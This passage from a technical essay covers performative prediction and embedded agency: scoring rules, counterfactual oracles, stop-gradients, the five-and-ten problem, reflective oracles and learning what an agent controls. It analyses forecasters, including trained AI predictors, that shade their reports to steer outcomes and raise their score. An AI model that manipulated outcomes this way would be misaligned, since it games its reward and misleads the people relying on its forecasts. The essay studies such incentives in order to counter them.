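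Even a predictor that doesn't model its own influence can drift to a self-fulfilling answer, as Vanessa Kosoy showed in the same discussion. Suppose a machine repeatedly predicts A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats B's probability as fixed, estimates it from past results, and predicts B with that frequency. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate rises. If it predicts B 90% of the time, B happens 90.1% of the time. The estimate keeps rising until the machine always predicts B. The newspaper that prints the probability produced by its last forecast drifts to 0.1 or 0.9 in the same way. A predictor with no concept of itself doesn't search for a convenient future, but feedback from its forecasts can still determine which future it ends up predicting.

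### What a reward for accuracy pays for

An obvious way to get honest forecasts is to pay for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which honest reporting is optimal when the forecast has no influence. It is strictly proper if every other report then earns less. Under one such rule, the quadratic score, a newspaper that announces probability p receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if there is a run and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if there isn't. If the true probability of a run is q, its expected score is

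q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy, which disappears when p equals q. The other two depend only on how predictable the outcome is. They add up to 1 if the outcome is certain and 0.5 if it is as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster without influence can't change them, so it should report q. But the newspaper's announcement also determines q, so the newspaper can score higher by making the outcome easier to predict.

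| Announced risk of a run | Resulting risk | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain gets the highest score. Compared with an honest forecast of 90%, it loses 0.006 through inaccuracy and gains 0.078 because the outcome is more predictable. The scoring rule is the same for both outcomes, so announcing a certain run scores higher than announcing no run only because it leaves a smaller chance of the opposite outcome, 5.4% rather than 8.1%.

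A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own influence is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such reports can be dishonest under every strictly proper rule, even when there is only one honest report. Suppose readers respond more weakly, so that the risk after announcing p is 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest report is the fixed point, 0.6, which has an expected score of 0.52. Announcing that a run is certain raises the risk to only 0.8, but has an expected score of 0.60.

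Their proof relies on a feature that all strictly proper rules share. The expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p, written G(p), must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph sags below the straight line between any two of its points. This is because a forecaster who knows more must be able to expect a higher score, so probabilities near 0 and 1 score higher on average than those in between. If announcing any probability made it the true one, then for any number strictly between 0 and 1, some other number would have a higher expected score. If readers' responses then pull the true probability very slightly back towards the original number, only that number is still accurate, but expected scores hardly change and the other number still scores higher.

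This is the usual situation. At a fixed point, a small change in the report alters the expected score at the rate f′(p) × G′(p), where f′ and G′ are the slopes of the two curves. The formula omits the penalty for inaccuracy, which grows with the square of the error and so is negligible for small changes. For the bank, lowering the announcement from 10% to 9% raises the score by about 0.006. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only if one of the slopes is zero there. Either a small change in the forecast has no effect, or the fixed point lies at the bottom of G, which is at 0.5 for the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if nature draws a smooth response function at random, without giving any exact value or slope a positive probability, such a coincidence has probability zero. Their theorem doesn't cover forecasts of 0 and 1, but a forecast of 1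 is accurate only if a run is certain once the bank's customers have been told to expect it.

### How large the error can be

For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of a performatively optimal report is at most

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

Here the report p lists a probability for each outcome, and ‖p − f(p)‖ is the straight-line distance between the report and the resulting probabilities f(p). ‖Df(p)‖ measures how strongly those probabilities respond to a small change in the report. ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of G at p, which measures how much the forecaster gains by shifting the outcome. γ is the curvature of G at p in the direction where G curves least, which determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows.

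For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the announced risk p can differ from the true one by at most the slope of f times the distance between p and 1/2. For example, if the risk after announcing p is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, a forecast of 60% would be accurate, but a forecast of 65% gets the highest expected score and produces a risk of 61.25%. The error of 3.75 points equals the bound.

A forecaster can steer a lot while making only a small error. Suppose readers are so trusting that a forecast of p makes the risk 0.05 + 0.9p. The honest forecast is the fixed point, 50%, but reports of 0% and 100% tie for the highest expected score. Each is wrong by only 5 points, because the resulting risk is 5% or 95%, so anyone who checked only whether forecasts matched outcomes would think this forecaster fairly good. Oesterheld and colleagues also limit the distance between the optimal report and the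 fixed point. If L, the strongest response of the risk to the forecast, is below 1, this limit is 1/(1 − L) times the limit on the error, or 10 times in this example.

### Choosing a better scoring rule

The bound suggests using a rule whose G curves sharply compared with its slope. With two outcomes, such a rule can make the error as small as one likes. For example, if the slope of G at p is e^(Kp) for some constant K, then the curvature of G is K times its slope, and the error is at most the slope of f divided by K.

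Keeping the error small requires penalties that vary enormously with the probability reported. The slope of f in the bank example is never more than 1.245, so a K of about 25 keeps the error below 5 points. A small misreport near a probability of 2/3 is then penalized about 63 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. Keeping the error below 1 point takes a K of about 125, and the ratio rises to about a billion. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and that an AI system trained this way might predict much worse where the stakes are low. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

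The rule also does not stop the forecaster from choosing among fixed points. Because G is convex, a fixed point that lies between two others never scores highest, so the newspaper would never pick 0.6. The exponential rule gives higher scores to higher probabilities. With a K of 125, the newspaper scores highest by announcing about 91%, which is nearly accurate. If the designer reverses the rule so that the stakes rise towards zero, the newspaper scores highest by announcing about 9.5%, which is also nearly accurate. The designer's choice of scoring rule therefore in effect determines whether a run is likely.

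With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and G has contour lines there, like height on a map. A forecaster can move its report sideways along a contour, and readers may respond in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, which raises the forecaster's expected score. A rule could discourage this only if the uphill direction turned quickly along the contour, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is always a stretch where it turns slowly. Their lower bound on the error is small, roughly 0.013 times the strength of the influence when the influence is weak. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect scoring rule but doesn't show that the best one would perform badly.

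A simulation of forecasts over five outcomes shows what errors the ordinary quadratic score might produce. It used 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions and computed the optimal report for each, except for 52 runs that were stopped after two minutes. Across the remaining 948, the average inaccuracy was 0.100, about the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. A quarter of the reports had an inaccuracy below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138. The optimal reports were further from the fixed points, at an average distance of 0.152. These figures describe random functions, and real readers may respond much more weakly or more regularly. But the simulated forecasters had no motive except their score, and their errors were large enough to matter in practice.

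### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Another remedy is to score the forecaster only on events that its forecast couldn't affect. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed such a design, the counterfactual oracle, in 2017. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's system writes a forecast every evening, and a random draw then decides whether the paper prints it. On one evening in ten, say, the editor locks the forecast away unread, waits to see whether there is a run, and scores it. On the other evenings, the paper prints the forecast without scoring it.

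Influencing readers can't improve the system's score, because the system is scored only when nobody reads the forecast. Its best report is therefore the risk of a run if nobody sees the forecast. It has no information about whether anyone will read the forecast on a given evening, so it reports this number every time. The system doesn't search for a fixed point, so nobody has to choose among 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

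For the same reason, the printed forecast may be wrong. If the risk without a forecast is 15% and readers react to the number as usual, printing it lowers the risk to about 12.5%. The gap is much larger when forecasts are self-defeating. If the risk is 80% without a forecast and the central bank reacts to alarming forecasts as before, the oracle prints 80%, the central bank steps in, and the risk falls to 32%. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw would be badly misled if he took 80% as the current risk, but the central bank has learned what would happen if nobody acted, which is what it needed to know.

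Readers therefore have to remember which question the oracle answers, and they get no forecast on one evening in ten. The system also learns only from those evenings, when the forecast is locked, so it may do poorly in situations that rarely occur on them.

A system can sometimes influence outcomes even when its forecast is locked away. If depositors still remember Monday's printed forecast on Tuesday, a system that optimizes its total score could use Monday's forecast to make Tuesday's outcome easier to predict. To prevent this, engineers would have to make it optimize each evening's score separately. Copies of the system can also create a problem. If a rival paper prints the output of the same software while the editor's copy stays locked away, a system that conditions on its own report will predict that the rival's readers will respond to the same number, so it again has an incentive to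 steer the outcome.

Bunthut suggested achieving something similar by choosing the question. A user can ask what will happen if he does a certain thing immediately, before he learns anything else. Because the question specifies the act, the answer can't influence the result by changing what he does. Bunthut doubted that this would help when many people act on the predictions they receive, as they do in a bank run.

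### Holding the effects of a forecast fixed

The other main remedy keeps the forecast public but ignores its influence during training. Engineers usually train a predictor by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Here they calculate the gradient as if q, the probability that results from the forecast, were constant. Programmers call this a "stop-gradient", after a software function that treats a quantity as fixed in such calculations.

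Under the quadratic score, the expected score changes with the announcement at the rate 4(q − p) if q is held fixed. If the calculation includes the effect on q, the rate is

4(q − p) + (4p − 2) f′(p).

When the newspaper forecasts a run with 100% probability, q is 0.946. The first rate is then −0.216, so training on it lowers the forecast. That training stops at the honest forecast of 90%, where the first rate is zero. The full rate is +0.314 at 100%, so training on it keeps the forecast there. At 90%, the full rate is about +1.02, so training on it raises the forecast.

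With the effect held fixed, the only places where training can stop are the fixed points of f. They are performatively stable, meaning that each is the best forecast for the outcomes that it brings about. The newspaper no longer gains by making the world more predictable or by shading its numbers. It also has no preference between 0.1 and 0.9. With small enough steps and exact gradients, it ends up at whichever of the two lies on the same side of 0.6 as its first forecast. The choice of fixed point therefore depends on the starting forecast and the details of the training procedure. (Whether training reaches a fixed point at all in less tidy cases is a separate question.)

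Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some ordinary training already works this way. The system makes a forecast, an outcome occurs, and the program calculates the gradient of the score, treating that outcome as fixed. Other common methods do reward the forecast's influence on the outcome. If the system tries many announcements and learns the average score of each, it will find that announcing that a run is certain earns 0.892 and announcing a 90% chance earns 0.820. Engineers can also reward this influence by accident if they test several training procedures and keep the one whose forecasts earn the highest total score, since this favours procedures that exploit it.

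One can also judge forecasts by regret, the difference between the score a forecaster received and the score it could have received for the same outcomes. Suppose the newspaper always announces that a run is certain. For the outcomes that followed, announcing 94.6% would have scored 0.898 on average instead of 0.892, so its regret is about 0.006 per forecast. An honest forecast of 90% has an average regret of zero, although its score is lower. Under some technical conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero in the long run if and only if average prediction error does. The forecasts need not converge and could keep moving between 0.1 and 0.9. A market can have a similar effect, since traders who are each too small to move the price much will together produce a price close to a fixed point.

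The distinction between a forecast and its effects resembles the one between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory, but the two don't match exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that follows CDT and thinks its report is correlated with the outcome without causing it. Only fixed points are ratifiable for this agent, while an agent that conditions on its report would choose the performatively optimal report. But the newspaper's forecast does cause depositors to act. If the newspaper follows CDT, knows this and wants a high score, it will announce that a run is certain. Forecasting without steering thus requires the newspaper to ignore an effect it may know about.

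A stop-gradient can't guarantee that a trained system will forecast without steering. It determines how training changes the system, but the resulting system may pursue something else when it meets new questions, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the stop-gradient works as intended, depositors may still get the 90% forecast and the bank run that goes with it. An editor who starts training at a low number to avoid this is steering the outcome in the system's place. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could try using such predictors only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. Someone would then have to know enough about f to establish this before the system makes its first forecast.

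## Can an agent's model of the world contain the agent?

FixDT requires an agent to have beliefs about its own act. Dai's updateless agent is a program inside a larger program, and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own actions along with everything else. All three kinds of agent need a model of the world that includes themselves, and it is not obvious that they can have one.

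### Why an exact self-model is hard

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can't contain a model of the world in every detail, because the part of the model describing the agent would alone be as big as the agent. A short self-description is easier, since a program can contain its own source code. But problems arise when the program runs that code to find out what it will do. Suppose two large depositors use software to decide whether to withdraw, and each program tries to predict the other by running it. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

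Even a prediction that finishes in time can be impossible to get right. Suppose a predictor could read the code of any program and always predict correctly whether the program will output 1 or 0. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong.

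AIXI avoids the contradiction because none of its hypotheses includes AIXI itself. For every environment in its prior, some program can approximate the probabilities from below, by printing estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI finds the best action by weighing all these environments, and no program can approximate the result in that way. A world that contains AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any world in AIXI's prior. If two such agents play a game, neither agent's prior includes the true world, which means that neither prior has a "grain of truth".

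An agent whose prior leaves out the true world still predicts, over time, almost as well as the best hypothesis it has. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1000, the agent always gives the observed history at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gave it, however long the history grows. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, that its probabilities may be badly calibrated and that it may get causes wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true world is in the prior.

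### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can cause trouble even when nobody else is predicting the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

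One would expect it to find no such proof. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, every statement that begins "if the agent takes $10" is true. The argument below uses P, the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
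2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own system of logic can reproduce it.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

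The agent makes no logical mistake, and P is true. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent with less time would miss the proof and take the $10 by default.

A different agent might search for proofs about what each act yields, shortest first, and take the act that yields more according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world it soon proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. But as the world becomes more complicated, the sensible proofs get longer while the misleading ones hardly do. If someone rewrites the world's program in a convoluted but equivalent form, the agent finds a misleading proof first.

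An agent that reasons with probabilities faces a similar obstacle. If it is certain that it will take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 gives 0/0, as it did for Emmy. The rejected act then has no defined value, whereas in logic every claim about it is true. A designer could fill the gap with a convention, such as treating the act as worth nothing. But an agent that was certain it would take the $5 would then take it and never observe anything to correct the convention.

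A standard Bayesian agent has difficulty avoiding this certainty, because the rules of probability require it to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows, and its act follows from its code. Levi would forbid credences about one's own options, but an agent that models its own body as part of the world can hardly leave out what the body will do. Intervening on the act would give the right answer here, provided the agent knows where to draw the boundary between itself and the rest of the world. Someone who describes the problem from outside has already drawn that boundary. For the agent itself, supposing that the code returns "$10" means supposing something logically false, a difficulty that functional decision theory also faces.

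People easily take the $10. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because the $5 still looks worse. The agent's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody yet understands how an agent with this much self-knowledge should work out what its options would lead to. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will make this mistake.

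### Small random deviations

An agent can't be sure its hardware will work, so it is never completely certain of its act. This uncertainty makes the probability of taking the $10 greater than zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. If the agent is 95% sure that it is in the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still mislead it about the cases in which it is. If it expects to take the $10 only when its hardware fails, it will judge the $10 by the other effects of a failure, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic-ray case.

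A better repair is to make the agent take each option now and then, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. Suppose it faces the choice 1,000 times and takes the option it doesn't favour in one round in a hundred. It will receive $10 about ten times, which is enough to correct the belief that the $10 brings nothing. But the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those ten rounds as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

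Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action habitually. In their example, someone is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's code. Exploration could make stealing look attractive, because a theft that results from a rare random deviation might go unpunished, but an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would never get the job. So exploration works much better for the five-and-ten problem than for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to what it expects the agent to do.

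An agent that follows FixDT avoids dividing by zero in another way. As in the cosmic-ray case, it picks the better of two fixed points, here the certainty that it will take the $10, without having to condition on an act it is sure it won't perform. But it still needs correct information about the alternatives. That information is now in the map b, which takes each possible belief to what would hold if the agent had that belief.

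### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way for programs to predict themselves without contradiction. It relies on an oracle, which in computer science is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A program asks a reflective oracle whether some program T, given a certain input, outputs 1 with probability above q. Since T may itself consult the oracle, the question can be partly about the oracle's own answers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give these rules:

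- If the probability is above q, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below q, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

(If T might run forever without an output, the oracle may assign that missing probability to either output.)

Now suppose T is designed to contradict the oracle's prediction of its output. It queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, T outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no. If r is below 1/2, the oracle should always answer yes. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because T then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the query uses 0.3 instead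 of 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time, and T outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The same device can help with the regulators who guarantee all deposits once the forecast of a run reaches 0.5. Suppose they stop reading the newspaper and instead ask the oracle whether the probability of a run is above 0.5, and they guarantee deposits if it answers yes. The oracle answers yes half the time and a run occurs the other half, so a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. If the regulators keep responding to the printed forecast, every forecast is still wrong.

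A program can use the oracle to estimate a probability by repeatedly halving the range. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the random answers prevent a program from determining the exact value, and that this is how the oracle avoids contradiction.

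The rules ensure consistency but may allow several consistent answers. Suppose a program estimates its own probability p of outputting 1 in this way, as precisely as it needs to, and then outputs 1 with probability f(p), where f is the newspaper's response function. An oracle could put that probability at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and the rules don't determine which.

### Agents that predict one another

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why agents would want such consistency. Suppose players know the repeated game they are playing, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, and respond as well as they can to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But for this to hold, the strategies the players consider must include the ones that players with such beliefs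 would choose.

Only small sets with this property were known. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round, so it never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is also in the set. Leike and colleagues note that the set loses this property if "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is added. An agent that responds optimally usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts.

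Their solution is to consider all programs that can consult the same reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy, and it also includes optimal responses. Suppose an agent can do A or B, which are worth V(A) and V(B) on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2,

and asks whether that probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent does A. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both acts are equally good. The agent's predictions, which average over all programs in the set, can also come from a program in the set. The agent is therefore one of the programs that it considers possible, and so are other agents like it.

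In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Bayesian players with these beliefs who care little about later rounds end up playing each side about half the time, although Bayesian theory does not require them to randomise. They randomise because the two sides become equally good and the oracle breaks the tie.

An earlier proof by John Nachbar had seemed to rule out such results by showing that several natural requirements on a set of strategies can't all hold. One requirement is that for every strategy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their set doesn't meet this requirement. It contains a strategy that in round t asks the oracle what the t-th program would do, and then does the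 opposite. No deterministic program in the set can follow that strategy in every round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty. If small random amounts change the payoffs in matching pennies, the two sides are almost never exactly equally good, so rational players don't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real numbers can't enter the payoffs in their setting, because it allows only countably many possibilities, and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. This answer protects the theorem, but it also makes the result look fragile, since real payoffs seldom produce exact ties. (They also found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.)

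A grain of truth does not guarantee good decisions when the players don't know the game. Suppose one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins a third. Either could win every round by changing its habit. Leike and colleagues show that both can have priors that include the true world but make any change look likely to bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1 over time. They may still respond badly in situations that never arise.

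Meulemans and colleagues extend these results to embedded agents, which have beliefs about whole universes and treat their own acts as evidence. With a reflective oracle, the universe that such agents create together is among those they consider possible. The agents' priors give every finite history a positive probability, because some program prints it, so conditioning on an unlikely act never leads to 0/0. But the expectations that result from this conditioning can still be absurd. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never settle on the best response, even by the standard of its own beliefs and even though it has a grain of truth. This failure depends on the programming language used to define which universes are simple, and an agent that plans further ahead as time passes can avoid it.

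They also propose a different oracle, which only answers questions about the predictions of one shared prior. When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle can assign its missing probability to any output, which distorts the prior's preference for simple explanations. The new oracle leaves that probability out. But all agents have to use the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can only approximate its best plan.

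### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show how to approximate one. Their procedure starts with rough answers to a few questions, runs the relevant programs for a few steps and checks whether the answers are consistent. It then adds another question, increases the precision and running time, and backtracks whenever it gets stuck. The answers converge on those of a reflective oracle, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but no one can tell at any point how close they are.

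Wyeth and Hutter regard the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, because including the agent in its own model may make it easier to approximate than ordinary AIXI. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation. It is unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself, and the approach doesn't explain how Emmy should reason about a world much bigger than she is. Infra-Bayesianism tries to do without the grain of truth instead of enlarging the prior until it has one.

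The theorems also assume that all agents consult the same oracle. If several sets of expectations about one another are consistent, the oracle has already selected one for everybody. Real depositors have no shared oracle, and whether they end up at a 10% or a 90% risk of a run depends on how they come to expect the same thing.

### Predicting actions with the same prior as percepts

A more direct approach is to keep AIXI's kind of prior, without an oracle, and use it to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's behaviour can therefore change its beliefs about the environment, as in evidential decision theory. Researchers had generally assumed, but not proved, that this approach would fail.

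The main worry is that the agent's actions come from a calculation that is harder than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple world where the percept copies the action. Ordinary AIXI can learn this whatever the actions are. If the copying world starts with a weight of 1/1000, AIXI gives the entire sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1000, however long it is, which is possible only if its later predictions become almost certain. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions, which no program can generate, that makes this probability fall to zero, so the agent never fully learns the rule.

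The probabilities that joint AIXI assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its prior stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter get a better result by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 at every step. They show that the agent then learns any deterministic environment that a program can compute, meaning that its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also describe a mixture whose hypotheses still predict actions but gain weight only by predicting percepts. This mixture always gives the percepts at least as high a probability as AIXI does, apart from a constant factor, so it would learn the copying rule too.

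These results don't show how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions. Its policy may never produce the adversary's sequence, so the failure may never happen. The guarantee for the rescaled version covers only percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but choosing well also requires predicting what would follow the actions it rejects. For example, an agent that always takes the $5 can predict its payment perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the $10.

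## Can an agent learn what it controls?

An accurate forecaster can be as wrong about its own influence as an agent that always takes the $5 is about what it would get by taking the $10. The newspaper could find f by fitting a curve if it could print any number and see the resulting probability of a run. But for each bank, it sees only whether a run followed the number it actually printed.

This matters especially for an agent that chooses among self-fulfilling beliefs. In *FixDT*, Demski points out that doing without a list of available actions gains little if engineers must still tell a robot which parts of the world respond to its expectations. The robot should be able to learn for itself that its motor responds to them. Demski doubts that it can in general, but he gives reasons for pessimism rather than a proof.

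### A false hypothesis that never loses

Demski's main example is easy to apply to the bank. Suppose the newspaper is considering two hypotheses about its readers. One is the true response function f. Under the other, the risk of a run always ends up halfway between the forecast and 0.9:

h(p) = (p + 0.9)/2.

The newspaper's map b is the average of the two, with weight w on h and 1 − w on f. A forecast of 0.9 is a fixed point of both hypotheses and therefore of b. Any other fixed point has to satisfy

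(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6) = −w / (3(1 − w)).

The left side is lowest at p = 0.35, where it equals −0.0625. The right side drops below that once w exceeds about 0.158. From then on, 0.9 is the only fixed point, so a newspaper that follows FixDT has to print it. Runs then occur 90% of the time, as both hypotheses predict, so no outcome favours either hypothesis and w stays the same however many banks the newspaper covers.

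This can happen to a newspaper whose beliefs are nearly right. If w is 16%, the newspaper is 84% sure of f and expects a forecast of 0.1 to produce a risk of about 16%, which it would much prefer to 90%. A single forecast of 0.1 with no run after it would reduce w to below 10% and restore a low fixed point. But the newspaper never makes that forecast, because it believes the forecast would be false. A newspaper that followed causal decision theory and wanted fewer runs would print a low number straight away, accurate or not, and would soon learn how readers respond. The trap therefore comes from the epistemic constraint as much as from the lack of data.

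With less weight on h, the newspaper usually learns the truth, but it can be unlucky. If w starts at 10%, the lowest fixed point is about 0.19. When the newspaper prints 0.19, runs happen 15% of the time. If h were true, the rate would be 55%, so most of the evidence counts against h. But under Bayes' rule, one run multiplies the odds of h by 3.6. There is about a 25% chance of a run at either of the first two banks, which would lift w above the threshold and lead the newspaper to print 0.9 from then on.

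### Why attractive fixed points are easier to learn

Demski thinks of hypotheses as traders in a market and of their weights as the traders' wealth. A hypothesis gains weight when it pulls the forecast towards what then happens. This rewards hypotheses that point to an attractive fixed point.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one puts the risk of a run at 0.10 and the other at 0.14, whatever the newspaper prints. The newspaper prints the average, 0.12, and runs occur 10.9% of the time. That is closer to 0.10, so the first hypothesis gains weight and the forecast falls, which lowers the true risk towards 0.10. Now suppose the hypotheses put the risk at 0.60 and 0.64. The newspaper prints 0.62, and runs occur 62.4% of the time. That is closer to 0.64, so the first hypothesis loses weight, even though 0.60 is the fixed point and would have been exactly right if the newspaper had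 printed it.

This help is only local. In the earlier trap, 0.1 was also an attractive fixed point of f, but that did not help a newspaper that was printing 0.9, because readers bring the risk closer to 0.1 only when the forecast is already below 0.6. Demski also warns that the attractive fixed points can be terrible while the repulsive ones are wonderful, since the world's response determines whether a fixed point is attractive or repulsive.

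### Learning which of two systems one controls

Vanessa Kosoy was more hopeful. In a review that appears with *FixDT*, she asks what is so bad about keeping to attractive fixed points. She also notes that Demski never specified his theory for a sequence of decisions, which any result about learning would need, and she sketches how one might do it.

Her agent watches two systems, say lamps A and B, each of which is on or off at every step. It controls one of them and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If the agent gives the lamp it controls a probability x of being on, the lamp is on with probability

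m(x) = ½ + ½ ∛(2x − 1).

When the agent thinks one outcome is more likely but isn't certain, that outcome happens more often than the agent expects. If its credence that the lamp will turn on is 0.6, the lamp turns on 79% of the time, and if its credence is 0.4, the lamp turns on only 21% of the time. The credence matches the lamp's actual frequency only at the fixed points 0, ½ and 1, and ½ is repelling.

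Let w be the weight the agent gives to the hypothesis that it controls A. Its credence that A will be on must then satisfy x = w m(x) + (1 − w)/2. One solution is ½, and the other two are

x = ½ ± ½ w^(3/2).

At even odds these are about 0.68 and 0.32. Suppose the agent wants both lamps on and adopts a credence of 0.68 for each. If it controls A, then A is on 85% of the time and B half the time. The agent sees A on and B off in 43% of steps, and each such step multiplies the odds that it controls A by 5.8. It sees the reverse in 7% of steps, each of which divides the odds by 5.8. As w rises, so does the highest credence available for A, which reaches 0.93 when w is 0.9. Eventually the agent becomes almost certain, correctly, that A will be on. If it controls B instead, the same process makes it almost certain that B will be on.

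Whether the agent can learn what it controls depends on the shape of m. Kosoy points out that the method fails if a cube replaces the cube root, which makes the lamp's probability closer to ½ than the agent's credence (50.4% for a credence of 0.6). For any w below 1, the only fixed point is then ½. Both lamps behave like fair coins, as both hypotheses predict, so the agent learns nothing. A lamp that simply copies the agent's credence fails for the same reason, since x = wx + (1 − w)/2 also has ½ as its only solution unless the agent is already certain that it controls A. Demski's simplest robot, whose motor runs with exactly the probability it expects, therefore could not learn this way either.

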